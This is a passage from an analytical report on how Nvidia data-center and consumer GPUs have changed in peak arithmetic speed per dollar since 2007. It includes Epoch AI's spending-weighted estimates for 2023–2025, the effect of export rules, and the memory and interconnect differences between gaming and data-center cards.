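|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C870 | 2007 | $1,499 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 11 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| C2050 | 2010 | $2,499 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 33 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| K40 | 2013 | $5,499 | 5.04 | 5.04 | 161 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| K80 | 2014 | $5,000 | 8.74 | 8.74 | 280 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| M40 | 2015 | none announced | 6.8 | 6.8 | 218 | unknown | unknown |
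| P100 | 2016 | $5,700 | 9.5 | 19 | 304 | 1.67 | 3.3 |
| V100 | 2017 | about $10,000 | 15.7 | 125 | 2,000 | 1.57 | 12.5 |
| A100 | 2020 | $15,000 | 19.5 | 312 | 4,992 | 1.30 | 20.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | $30,000 | 66.9 | 989 | 15,831 | 2.23 | 33.0 |
| B200 (GB200) | 2024 | $37,000 | 80 | 2,500 | 40,000 | 2.16 | 67.6 |
| B300 (GB300) | 2025 | $43,000 | 80 | 2,500 | 60,000 | 1.86 | 58.1 |

Dividing each row by the one before it gives the size of each step. The M40 drops out because it has no price.

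| Step | Price | FP16 speed | FP32 per dollar | FP16 per dollar | TPP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C870 to C2050 | 1.7x | 3.0x | 1.8x | 1.8x | 1.8x |
| C2050 to K40 | 2.2x | 4.9x | 2.2x | 2.2x | 2.2x |
| K40 to K80 | 0.9x | 1.7x | 1.9x | 1.9x | 1.9x |
| K80 to P100 | 1.1x | 2.2x | 0.95x | 1.9x | 0.95x |
| P100 to V100 | 1.8x | 6.6x | 0.94x | 3.8x | 3.8x |
| V100 to A100 | 1.5x | 2.5x | 0.83x | 1.7x | 1.7x |
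| A100 to H100 | 2.0x | 3.2x | 1.7x | 1.6x | 1.6x |
| H100 to B200 | 1.2x | 2.5x | 0.97x | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| B200 to B300 | 1.2x | 1.0x | 0.86x | 0.86x | 1.3x |

FP32 on general-purpose cores has hardly become cheaper since 2014. The K80 delivered 1.75 billion operations per second per dollar, and the GB300 delivers 1.86 billion. After adjusting for inflation, the gain is about 1.5x in eleven years. Since the K80, only the H100 has clearly improved on its predecessor in FP32 operations per second per dollar.

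FP16 speed per dollar grew roughly 20% a year from the V100 to the A100 and again from the A100 to the H100, then about 40% a year from the H100 to the GB200.

### More cores, 2007 to 2014

The C870 had 128 cores running at 1.35 GHz, each doing two operations per cycle, for a total of 346 billion operations a second. bit-tech's *Nvidia joins GPGPU race* reported "over 500 GigaFLOPS" for the same card. That matches the 518 billion you get by counting three operations per cycle, since these early cores could sometimes do an extra multiplication alongside the multiply-add. The table leaves out the extra multiplication, as Del Sozzo and colleagues do. Including it would raise the C870's figure by 50% and cut every later gain measured from it by a third.

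The C2050, from the Fermi generation, had 448 cores at 1.15 GHz and was three times as fast. Part of its 1.8x gain per dollar had already come with a card in between, the C1060 of 2008. Tom's Hardware's *Second-gen Tesla Packs More Memory, Bandwidth, Processing Horsepower* listed the C1060 at $1,699 and about 900 billion operations per second, a figure that also appears to count three operations per cycle. At two per cycle, the card would reach about 600 billion, or 0.35 billion per dollar. On that basis, Fermi improved FP32 speed per dollar by only about 17% in two years.

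Fermi's main gain was in FP64, which scientific simulations need. NVIDIA (2010) said Fermi was seven times as fast in FP64 as the C1060's generation, which works out to nearly five times as much FP64 speed per dollar. In the same data sheet, NVIDIA advertised supercomputing at a tenth of the cost of quad-core CPUs, not of older GPUs.

The C2070 used the same Fermi chip with 6 GB of memory instead of 3 GB and sold for $3,999. Its arithmetic speed was the same, so FP32 speed per dollar fell to 0.26 billion FLOP/s, barely above the C870's. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the C2070 as one of their flagships. Choosing it to represent Fermi would show almost no improvement over Tesla by this measure.

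The next generation, Kepler, gained speed by adding cores. The K40 had 2,880 cores, 6.4 times as many as the C2050, though each ran about a quarter slower. An earlier Kepler card, the K20X, was better value. AnandTech listed it at around $3,799 with 3.95 TFLOPS. The K40 cost about 45% more and reached 4.29 TFLOPS, a 9% gain. Much of the extra money paid for memory, which doubled from 6 GB to 12 GB.

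The K80 put two Kepler chips on one card, each with its own 12 GB of memory, and programs had to split their work between them. When both cards boost to 875 MHz, the K40 reaches 5.04 TFLOPS and the K80 is 1.7 times as fast. AnandTech's figures show the K80 as twice as fast because they compare its boost clock with the K40's lower base clock.

Sources disagree about whether the K80 cost more or less than the K40. It was 9% cheaper according to AnandTech's launch prices, but about 30% more expensive according to *Introducing NVIDIA Tesla K80 GPU Accelerator*, from the reseller Microway. Both could be right if the K40's price had fallen to around $3,850 by the time the K80 came out. In that case, the K80 would have offered buyers 1.3x the K40's speed per dollar, rather than the 1.9x that launch prices imply.

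### Shorter numbers, 2015 and 2016

NVIDIA marketed the Maxwell-generation M40 for training neural networks and quoted up to 7 TFLOPS in FP32, while Epoch AI lists 6.8. The M40 was slower than the K80 as a whole but over 50% faster than either of the K80's two chips, and a program could use its full speed without splitting work between chips. Maxwell cut FP64 to a small fraction of FP32 speed.

Nvidia announced no price for the Tesla M40, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla M40 & M4 Server Cards* (2015). The M40 would have had to cost less than about $3,900 to beat the K80 in FP32 speed per dollar.

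Peak figures also leave out some of Maxwell's improvement. The Next Platform reported that Maxwell cores performed about 40% better than Kepler cores. Both generations' cores do at most two FP32 operations per cycle, so most of that gain must have come from keeping the cores busier.

The P100, from the Pascal generation, was the first Nvidia data-center GPU whose cores could run FP16 in hardware. Each core could do two FP16 multiply-adds in the time of one in FP32, so the card reached 19 TFLOPS in FP16, compared with 9.5 in FP32. Its FP32 speed was only 9% above the K80's and its price was 14% higher, so FP32 speed per dollar fell slightly, and the whole gain per dollar came from using FP16.

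TPP per dollar did not improve from the K80 to the P100, but AI developers who could train in FP16 got nearly twice as many operations per dollar.

Pascal also improved memory, which FLOP per dollar doesn't measure. It was the first Nvidia generation with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that this more than doubled the best memory bandwidth of the previous generation.

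### Tensor cores, 2017 and 2020

The V100, from the Volta generation, made the largest jump in the table. Nvidia enlarged the chip from 610 to 815 square millimeters, which made room for 43% more general-purpose cores and 640 tensor cores. The clock was 15% faster. FP32 speed rose 1.65x, and the price rose slightly more.

Tensor cores account for the V100's entire gain per dollar over the P100. Without them, the V100's FP16 speed would have been 31 TFLOPS on its general-purpose cores, or 3.1 billion operations per second per dollar, slightly below the P100's 3.3 billion. Tensor cores raised it to 125 TFLOPS, or 12.5 billion per dollar. The V100's price is uncertain, but at $12,000 the gain would still be 3.1x.

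The A100, from the Ampere generation, had fewer tensor cores than the V100 and ran them at a lower clock, but each did four times as much work per cycle:

| | V100 | A100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores | 640 | 432 | 0.68 |
| FP16 multiply-adds per core per cycle | 64 | 256 | 4.0 |
| Clock speed (GHz) | 1.53 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| FP16 speed (TFLOPS) | 125 | 312 | 2.5 |

Ampere's larger contribution was to 32-bit work. Its tensor cores could run TF32 at 156 TFLOPS, while the V100 could run 32-bit numbers only on its general-purpose cores, at 15.7 TFLOPS. Speed per dollar for 32-bit matrix multiplication rose about 6.6x in one generation. Tensor cores therefore became useful in 2017 for developers who used FP16 and in 2020 for those who needed something close to FP32. For programs that could not use tensor cores, FP32 speed per dollar fell 17%.

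The gains in FLOP per dollar from the V100 to the A100 and from the A100 to the H100 both depend on the price used for the A100. Epoch AI gives $15,000 as the release price but assumes $10,000 to $15,000 for 2022 and 2023. At $12,000 instead of $15,000, the gain from the V100 to the A100 rises from 1.7x to 2.1x, and the gain from the A100 to the H100 falls from 1.6x to 1.3x.

### Faster clocks and a second piece of silicon, 2022 and 2024

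The H100, from the Hopper generation, had 22% more tensor cores than the A100. Each did twice as much work per cycle, and the clock was 30% faster, so total tensor throughput was 3.2x the A100's. General-purpose throughput rose even more, because the number of general-purpose cores increased 2.4x and their clock speed 1.4x. A newer manufacturing process made these gains possible on a chip no larger than the A100's.

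Nvidia does not switch on every core it manufactures. The H100's silicon has 18,432 general-purpose cores, but according to Del Sozzo and colleagues the products have 16,896 or 14,592. Chips this large usually contain some defects, and spare cores let Nvidia sell chips it would otherwise have to throw away.

The H100 was 3.2 times as fast as the A100 but cost twice as much, so it delivered 1.6 times the speed per dollar. The A100 had become cheaper by early 2023, so the H100 then offered only about 1.3 times as much TPP per dollar, according to Epoch AI's price-performance data.

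The V100, A100 and H100 each used a single GPU die, or piece of silicon, with areas of 815, 826 and 814 square millimeters. These were close to the largest area that chipmaking equipment can print at once, so Nvidia could not make a single die much larger. In Blackwell, it joined two large dies with a fast link, so that software treats them as one GPU. The K80 had also contained two chips, but the connection between them was much slower and software treated them as separate GPUs.

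The GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in FP16, mostly because it has two dies, each about 1.26 times as fast as an H100. Nvidia's price per GPU rose by only about 23%, so speed per dollar doubled, the biggest improvement since the V100.

Much of that doubling depends on the H100's high launch price. Epoch AI puts the H100's 2025 price at $26,000, and at that price a GB200 offered 1.76 times as much TPP per dollar as an H100, not 2.0 times.

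### Blackwell Ultra and FP4

Blackwell Ultra, Nvidia's 2025 update, raised the peak speed of only one important format. These are dense speeds for the standalone chips, from Del Sozzo and colleagues, Epoch AI's hardware list and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*:

| Format | B200 (trillion operations per second) | B300 (trillion operations per second) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 1,125 | 1,125 | 1.0 |
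| FP16 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 1.0 |
| FP8 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 1.0 |
| FP4 | 9,000 | 13,500 | 1.5 |

FP4 is twice as fast as FP8 on the B200, which follows the usual rule, but three times as fast on the B300. Del Sozzo and colleagues give a ratio of 3.1 for the B300 because they use 14,000 TFLOPS for FP4, which is probably a rounded figure. Using 13,500 TFLOPS gives a ratio of 3 and lowers the B300's TPP from 56,000 to 54,000.

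The B300, or Blackwell Ultra, is much slower than the GB200 at 8-bit integer (INT8) math. Epoch AI's hardware list gives it 160 trillion INT8 operations per second, against 5,000 trillion for the GB200. Nvidia seems to have removed INT8 from the tensor cores. FP8 is as fast as before, so developers can switch formats, but software written for INT8 may run much more slowly.

Whether Blackwell Ultra is better value depends on how much of a buyer's work runs in FP4. Suppose a GB200 spends a fraction f of its time on FP4 arithmetic. A GB300 does that part 1.5 times as fast, so the whole job takes 1 − f/3 times as long. If the GB300 costs 16% more, it is cheaper per job only when 1.16 × (1 − f/3) < 1, so f has to exceed about 41%. Epoch AI expects a premium of 10% to 20%, which puts the threshold between 27% and 50%.

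The B300 also has more memory than the B200, about 268 GB usable against 180 GB. Epoch AI estimates that the extra memory could add about $6,000 to the price, which is the whole price difference between the two chips in the table. A company running a model that doesn't fit on a B200 may find the B300 worth buying even if it never uses FP4.

Whether the GB300 improves on the GB200 depends on the number format used to compare them. On Epoch AI's scale, where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1.00, the GB200 scores 1.76 and the GB300 scores 2.33, a gain of 32%. That gain comes entirely from FP4. In FP8 or FP16, the GB300 would score about 1.55, 12% below the GB200.

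Sun lists an FP4 training speed for Rubin that is 2.3 times the GB300's, so Rubin offers more FP4 performance per dollar than the GB300 at any price below about $100,000 per GPU.

### The decline of FP64

Nvidia added FP64 hardware in 2008 and improved it for fourteen years. At the prices above, FP64 speed rose from about 0.2 billion operations per second per dollar on the C2050 to 0.6 billion on the K80 and 1.1 billion on the H100. The M40 was an exception because Nvidia designed it for AI.

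The B300 reversed most of this progress. It belongs to Del Sozzo and colleagues' low-FP64 group, in which no GPU exceeds 1.97 TFLOPS. The K80 reached 2.91 TFLOPS in 2014 at less than an eighth of the price. At $43,000, the B300 delivers at most 0.046 billion FP64 operations per second per dollar, about the same as the C1060 did in 2008.

A laboratory that runs climate or physics simulations in FP64 would be better off with an H100 than a B300, because the H100 is at least 17 times as fast in FP64.

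### From the P100 to the GB300

Epoch AI compares the P100 with the GB300, released nine years later. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much but has roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar.

The numbers can be reconstructed from the table. The P100's $5,700 price in 2016 is about $7,700 in 2025 dollars, and 5.5 times that is $42,000, close to the estimated price of a GB300. Performance here means TPP, which is TFLOPS multiplied by bit width. The P100 has a TPP of 19 × 16, or 304, and the GB300 has 15,000 × 4, or 60,000, which is 197 times as much.

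A 37-fold gain is 5.2 doublings, since log₂ 37 = 5.2. The P100 card came out in June 2016 and Blackwell Ultra in August 2025, so the doubling time is 9.2 / 5.2, or about 1.8 years. This is growth of 48% a year. Other formats and starting points give very different results:

| Comparison with the GB300 | Speed | Speed per real dollar | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
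| From the P100, TPP | 200x | 37x | 48% | 1.8 |
| From the P100, FP16 | 132x | 24x | 41% | 2.0 |
| From the P100, FP32 on general-purpose cores | 8.4x | 1.5x | 5% | 15 |
| From the V100, TPP | 30x | 9.4x | 32% | 2.5 |
| From the V100, FP16 | 20x | 6.3x | 25% | 3.1 |

Epoch AI's comparison starts just before tensor cores arrived and ends with a chip whose TPP is 1.5 times what it would be without FP4. Both choices make progress look faster. Starting a year later, with the V100, lengthens the doubling time for TPP from 1.8 to 2.5 years. The V100's price is approximate, but that matters less than the starting point, since any price from $8,000 to $12,000 gives growth in TPP per dollar of 28% to 34% a year.

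## What the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought since 2023

Trend lines through chip models measure how the chips on sale improved, but buyers may have gained more or less because they spend far more on some chips than on others. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much peak performance per dollar as an H100, at the price Google paid its suppliers, but it accounted for less than 3% of spending on AI chips.

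Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025, measured in 2025 dollars. The growth rate fitted to its quarterly estimates is 49% a year (45% in nominal dollars), a doubling every 1.7 years.

### Weighting by spending

Written out for one quarter, Epoch AI's measure is:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

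The TPP bought by the average dollar is the average of each chip's TPP per dollar, weighted by its share of spending. Epoch AI lists five chips separately for the last quarter of 2025, with scores from 1.00 for the H100 to 5.88 for the TPU v6e. Their simple average is 3.07, but the spending-weighted average is 2.31 because 93% of the money went to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, which score 1.76 and 2.33.

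Weighting by spending also makes improvements appear later. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, and a trend line fitted to chip models would usually place it at that date. But Blackwell made up only 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and did not pass half until the second quarter of 2025, so its gain in FLOP per dollar appears about a year later in the weighted series.

### The chips and their prices

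The estimate covers 24 chips: seven from Nvidia, seven from AMD, six from Google, two from Huawei and one each from Amazon and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. It leaves out Intel's Gaudi and the chips that Microsoft, Meta and Tesla design for themselves.

Nvidia doesn't publish its sales of each chip, so Epoch AI estimates them. It splits the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware between chips using remarks from earnings calls, then divides each chip's share by an assumed price. The resulting unit counts are rough, and most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database span a factor of about two. An error that inflates every chip's sales by the same percentage doesn't change the average performance per dollar, but an error in price does. If buyers paid 10% less for a GB300 than Epoch AI assumes, they got 11% more chips, and so 11% more performance, per dollar.

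Epoch AI assigns each chip a single price, based on what buyers paid when it began shipping in volume, except for the H100 (grouped with the H200), whose assumed price falls each year. It then converts spending to 2025 dollars with the consumer price index. A chip with a fixed price can therefore gain performance per dollar only through inflation, which is why the GB200 rises from 1.72 to 1.76 in a year. The rest of the measured growth comes from the H100's falling assumed price and from buyers switching chips.

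### Rebuilding two quarters

Epoch AI's table lists each chip's score and the spending on it. Multiplying the two gives the computing power bought, where one unit is what a billion dollars of H100s would provide at their 2025 price.

| Quarter | Chip | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Score | Spending × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | A100 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| | H100/H200 | 1.83 | 0.80 | 1.46 |
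| | Other | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.52 |
| | **Total** | **3.78** | **0.92** | **3.47** |
| Q4 2025 | H100/H200 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| | GB200 | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.30 |
| | GB300 | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.63 |
| | Trainium2 (Amazon) | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.87 |
| | TPU v6e | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.58 |
| | Other | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.78 |
| | **Total** | **60.12** | **2.32** | **139.77** |

The H100's TPP of 15,831 equals 15,831 trillion bit-operations per second. Dividing this by $26,000 gives 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar. Multiplying that by 0.92 and by 2.32 gives Epoch AI's two published figures.

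The "Other" row shows high FLOP per dollar in early 2023 because about half of its spending went on Google's TPUs, which, like Trainium2, are counted at procurement cost. The next table repeats the calculation with only the A100, H100, GB200 and GB300 to check whether the TPUs and Trainium2 drive the trend.

| Quarter | Average, all chips | Average, four Nvidia chips | Blackwell's share of all spending |
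|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Q2 2023 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0% |
| Q3 2023 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0% |
| Q4 2023 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0% |
| Q1 2024 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0% |
| Q3 2024 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 1.13 | 20% |
| Q1 2025 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 47% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 1.76 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 2.02 | 72% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 2.13 | 79% |

A log-linear fit to the second column gives growth of 49% a year, the same as Epoch AI's result, and a fit to the third gives 51%. Custom chips and AMD's GPUs raise the average in every quarter but have almost no effect on its growth rate.

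### Flat until mid-2024, then steep

Epoch AI estimates that the FLOP per dollar bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. Most buyers had already moved to the H100, and the only Nvidia chip gaining share after that was the slower H20. The H100's FLOP per dollar rose as its price fell, but TPUs, which provide more FLOP per dollar, lost share for much of 2023.

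Growth in average FLOP per dollar then sped up to roughly a doubling each year as spending shifted to Blackwell chips. That shift was nearly complete by the last quarter of 2025, when the average rose only 2.5%. Moving all the remaining H100 and GB200 spending to the GB300 would have added only another 7%.

The table also separates growth in spending from growth in what a dollar buys. Computing power sold per quarter is the product of the two:

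| Change over the year | Spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 to Q4 2024 | 2.5x | 1.4x | 3.6x |
| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2.8x |

In 2024 buyers got more computing power mainly by spending more. In 2025 better value contributed slightly more than extra spending did.

### The H20 and export rules

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export limits on sales to China. It has about 15% of an H100's peak speed and cost around $12,000, so it scores 0.31 to 0.32. Chinese buyers paid about three times as much per operation as H100 buyers elsewhere. The US had banned exports of the faster A800 and H800 in October 2023, so Chinese buyers could not legally buy a better Nvidia chip.

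The H20 accounted for 8% to 11% of spending from early 2024 until the US restricted it in April 2025. In the first quarter of 2025, buyers spent $4.4 billion on the H20, which provided 2% of the computing power sold. Without it, the average for that quarter would have been 1.75 instead of 1.60.

Leaving out H20 sales changes the fitted growth rate only from 49% to 51% a year, because those sales came in the middle of the period. They had a much larger effect on when the growth occurred. Based on fits to the rebuilt averages, growth over the first six quarters would have been about 14% a year without the H20, instead of 7%. About 25% of the rise in the average between the first and third quarters of 2025 then came from the end of H20 sales to China, which had offered little performance for their price, rather than from better chips.

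### What twelve quarters can show

The three years contain the end of the move from the A100 to the H100 and one nearly complete move from the H100 to Blackwell. The fitted rate depends heavily on how much of the second move falls within the window:

| Quarters used in the fit | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q2 2024 | 7% |
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2024 | 19% |
| Q1 2024 to Q4 2025 | 83% |
| All twelve | 49% |

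Both eight-quarter rates lie outside Epoch AI's 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The bootstrap behind that interval can't measure how the rate varies across chip generations, because the data contain only one full change of generation.

Between the first and last quarters, which are 2.75 years apart, the average rose 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher because the average was flat at first and jumped later. Starting one quarter later, after TPUs had lost much of their share, gives 48% a year.

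Comparing two quarters at the same stage of a chip generation is a fairer test. The H100 first accounted for more than half of all spending in the second quarter of 2023, and Blackwell did so two years later. Between those quarters, average performance per dollar rose 2.27-fold, or 51% a year, which supports Epoch AI's figure of 49% as a description of the Blackwell cycle. The previous cycle was slower, with TPP per dollar at launch prices growing only about 20% a year from the A100 to the H100. Averaging the two cycles gives about 35% a year, which is probably a better guide to the lasting rate than 49%, though it rests on only two cycles.

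### Other prices and formats

Epoch AI's interval also leaves out uncertainty about prices. These are fits to the same twelve quarters with one input changed at a time:

| Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| H100 at $25,000 in every year | 42% |
| GB200 at $33,000 and GB300 at $38,000 | 55% |
| GB200 at $42,000 and GB300 at $49,000 | 43% |
| GB300 scored on 8-bit speed | 40% |

The $25,000 price comes from Epoch AI's own chip data in January 2026, which used it for every year. The price probably fell, given the shortage in 2023 and the reported price cut in 2024, but the assumed fall from $30,000 to $26,000 adds a good deal to the measured growth.

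The Blackwell prices are the ends of Epoch AI's ranges. The lower prices may be more accurate, because Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million. If overestimated prices caused the whole gap, the growth rate would be about 57%. But part of the gap may come from sales of the cheaper and slower B100, or from an error in how Epoch AI split revenue between generations.

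The last row of the table matters most to buyers who don't use FP4. The GB300 delivers less 8-bit speed per dollar than the GB200, and the average is flat at 1.91 in the last two quarters of 2025. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed to count the computing power the industry has sold, because AI companies now commonly run models in 8-bit formats. Using both 8-bit speed and a constant H100 price of $25,000 lowers the growth rate to about 34%.

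Peak arithmetic per dollar probably understates recent gains for a company whose main cost is serving AI agents. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined Epoch AI's sales data with an index of how well each chip runs agents. The index counts memory and the links between chips as well as computing power. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

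### Sales in 2026

Epoch AI has not extended the estimate to 2026. It updated the underlying sales database in late November, but its *Data Insights* list had no newer estimate of performance per dollar as of December 3.

Other figures suggest that growth in computing power per dollar slowed. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. For the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion, 2.1 times the year-earlier figure. If computing power sold was still growing at the average rate, a dollar bought only about 20% more than the year before. This comparison is crude because Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment and the 2.5-fold rate covers every maker and several years. A slow year would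 still fit the earlier pattern, since Blackwell already accounted for most of the spending and Rubin had barely started shipping.

Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales through its quarter ending in July 2026, according to Epoch AI. In November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the new generation was "off to an explosive start" (Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026)). The next jump in average FLOP per dollar should therefore begin in late 2026.

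Epoch AI also plans to price TPUs at the average paid by all buyers, including outside customers such as Anthropic. That would probably lower the TPUs' FLOP per dollar and slightly reduce the overall average, even if Google's chips and costs stayed the same.

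## The gap between consumer GPUs and data-center GPUs

AI companies spend most of their hardware money on data-center chips, although gaming cards offer far more peak arithmetic per dollar. When Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090 gaming card and the H100 data-center chip in late 2022, the RTX 4090 offered 23 times as much peak FP32 speed per dollar as the H100 and 6 times as much peak FP16 speed.

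In 2023, Epoch AI found that GPUs used for machine learning delivered fewer FP32 operations per dollar than GPUs in general. It guessed that FP32 performance doesn't reflect the shorter number formats AI developers use, and that part of the price pays for things other than arithmetic, such as fast links between chips. Both guesses hold up. Switching from FP32 to FP16 cuts the 2022 gap from 23x to 6x, which still leaves a 6x gap to explain.

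### Five generations of flagships

The table pairs Nvidia's top gaming card of each generation with its data-center flagship. Consumer prices are Nvidia's announced launch prices, and data-center prices are the launch estimates used earlier for the P100 through the GB200 (the version of the B200 in Nvidia's racks). Speeds are in TFLOPS, from Nvidia's specifications. The GTX 1080 Ti is no faster in FP16 than in FP32, so its FP32 speed appears twice.

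| Consumer card | Price | FP32 | Dense FP16 | Data-center GPU | Price | FP32 | Dense FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti (2017) | $699 | 11.3 | 11.3 | P100 (2016) | $5,700 | 9.5 | 19 |
| RTX 2080 Ti (2018) | $999 | 13.4 | 108 | V100 (2017) | about $10,000 | 15.7 | 125 |
| RTX 3090 (2020) | $1,499 | 35.6 | 142 | A100 (2020) | $15,000 | 19.5 | 312 |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | $1,599 | 82.6 | 330 | H100 (2022) | $30,000 | 66.9 | 989 |
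| RTX 5090 (2025) | $1,999 | 104.8 | 419 | GB200 (2024) | $37,000 | 80 | 2,500 |

Dividing speed by price gives these values, in billions of operations per second per dollar:

| Pair | FP32, consumer | FP32, data center | FP32 gap | FP16, consumer | FP16, data center | FP16 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti and P100 | 16.2 | 1.67 | 10x | 16.2 | 3.3 | 4.9x |
| RTX 2080 Ti and V100 | 13.5 | 1.57 | 9x | 108 | 12.5 | 8.6x |
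| RTX 3090 and A100 | 23.7 | 1.30 | 18x | 95 | 20.8 | 4.6x |
| RTX 4090 and H100 | 51.6 | 2.23 | 23x | 207 | 33.0 | 6.3x |
| RTX 5090 and GB200 | 52.4 | 2.16 | 24x | 210 | 67.6 | 3.1x |

The gap has widened in FP32, from about 10x to 24x. In FP16 it has fluctuated without a clear trend, and the newest of the five pairs has the smallest gap. The 8.6x for the RTX 2080 Ti is probably a little high, because Nvidia's own version of the card cost $1,199, not $999.

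Data-center GPUs went from 8 times the price of the gaming flagship to nearly 19 times. Their FP16 speed grew by a larger factor, from 1.7 times the gaming card's to 6 times. Nvidia widened the speed gap mostly by making each data-center tensor core bigger. The RTX 4090 has 512 tensor cores and the H100 has 528, but each H100 core does four times as much FP16 arithmetic per clock cycle.

Since gaming cards got tensor cores, their FP16 speed per dollar has grown more slowly than that of data-center GPUs. From the RTX 2080 Ti to the RTX 5090, it grew 1.9-fold in a little over six years, or 11% a year. From the V100 to the GB200, it grew 5.4-fold in a little under seven years, or 28% a year. Both rates use nominal prices.

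### Memory and links per dollar

Here is the newest pair again, with memory and connections included. The last three columns show what $1,000 buys at launch prices.

| Measure | RTX 5090 | GB200 | RTX 5090, per $1,000 | GB200, per $1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 speed (TFLOPS) | 104.8 | 80 | 52.4 | 2.2 | 24x |
| Dense FP16 speed (TFLOPS) | 419 | 2,500 | 210 | 67.6 | 3.1x |
| Memory (GB) | 32 | 186 | 16.0 | 5.0 | 3.2x |
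| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,792 | 8,000 | 896 | 216 | 4.1x |
| Link to other chips (GB/s) | 128 | 1,800 | 64 | 49 | 1.3x |

The gaming card is still ahead in every row, but its lead on memory is 3x to 4x instead of 24x, and the two cards are nearly equal on link bandwidth. The link figure overstates how well the RTX 5090 does, because its 128 GB/s also has to carry all traffic between the card and the rest of the computer.

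When training runs across many chips, the ratio of link speed to arithmetic speed matters because faster chips produce results to exchange more often. The GB200, a data-center chip, has 0.72 GB/s of link bandwidth per TFLOPS of FP16, 2.4x the RTX 5090's 0.31.

### What the higher price buys

Gaming cards use GDDR memory chips soldered to the circuit board around the processor, while data-center GPUs have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as the processor. The shorter distance allows more bandwidth and less delay, but stacking memory chips and joining them to the processor takes expensive equipment. Epoch AI says that Nvidia leaves HBM off its gaming GPUs to reduce costs.

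A model with 70 billion parameters in FP16 takes up 140 GB, which fits on one GB200 but needs five RTX 5090s. The five gaming cards cost about $10,000 at launch prices, against $37,000 for the GB200, but the owner has to split the model between them, and the cards have to exchange results over the slow link.

NVLink, Nvidia's data-center link, gives an H100 a bandwidth of 900 GB/s, about 7 times that of a PCI Express 5.0 slot, the standard connection inside a computer. A switch in the DGX H100 server lets all eight GPUs exchange data at that speed. The RTX 3090 had a slower NVLink connector, but Nvidia left it out of the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090.

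Data-center GPUs can offer more FP64 speed per dollar than consumer GPUs. The RTX 4090 runs FP64 at 1/64 of its FP32 speed, or 1.3 TFLOPS, while the H100 reaches 33.5 TFLOPS. Per dollar, the RTX 4090 delivers 0.8 billion FP64 operations per second and the H100 delivers 1.1 billion, so a physics laboratory got more for its money from the H100. This advantage has since disappeared at the top of Nvidia's range, where an RTX 5090 at launch price delivers about 18 times as much FP64 speed per dollar as a B300.

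Data-center GPUs also detect and correct memory errors as standard, and most gaming cards don't. Stray radiation and electrical faults occasionally flip a stored bit. If this happened once a year on each card, a gamer would probably never notice, but a cluster of 10,000 cards would average more than one error an hour, some of which could spoil a training run.

Consumer and data-center GPUs also differ in form factor. Data-center GPUs are flat modules or cards that rely on the server's fans or liquid cooling. An RTX 4090 has its own fans and takes up about three slots, so eight of them don't fit in an ordinary server.

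Data-center GPUs cost more than gaming GPUs but aren't faster at general-purpose computation. The RTX 5090 is 31% faster than the GB200 in FP32, and the RTX 4090 is 23% faster than the H100. Software that can't use tensor cores and fits in 24 or 32 GB of memory will usually run at least as fast on the gaming card.

### Running costs shrink the gap further

Comparing GPUs by purchase price alone favors cheap cards because it leaves out electricity and server space, which add proportionally more to the cost of a cheap card. The RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate in Epoch AI's data-center model, running it at full power costs about $420 a year, or a fifth of its launch price. The GB200 draws about 1,200 watts and costs about $880 a year to run, or 2.4% of its price.

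The table adds the cost of four years of electricity, then $1,250 per card for the server, based on an assumed $10,000 server that holds eight cards.

| FP16 speed per dollar, consumer divided by data center | RTX 4090 and H100 | RTX 5090 and GB200 |
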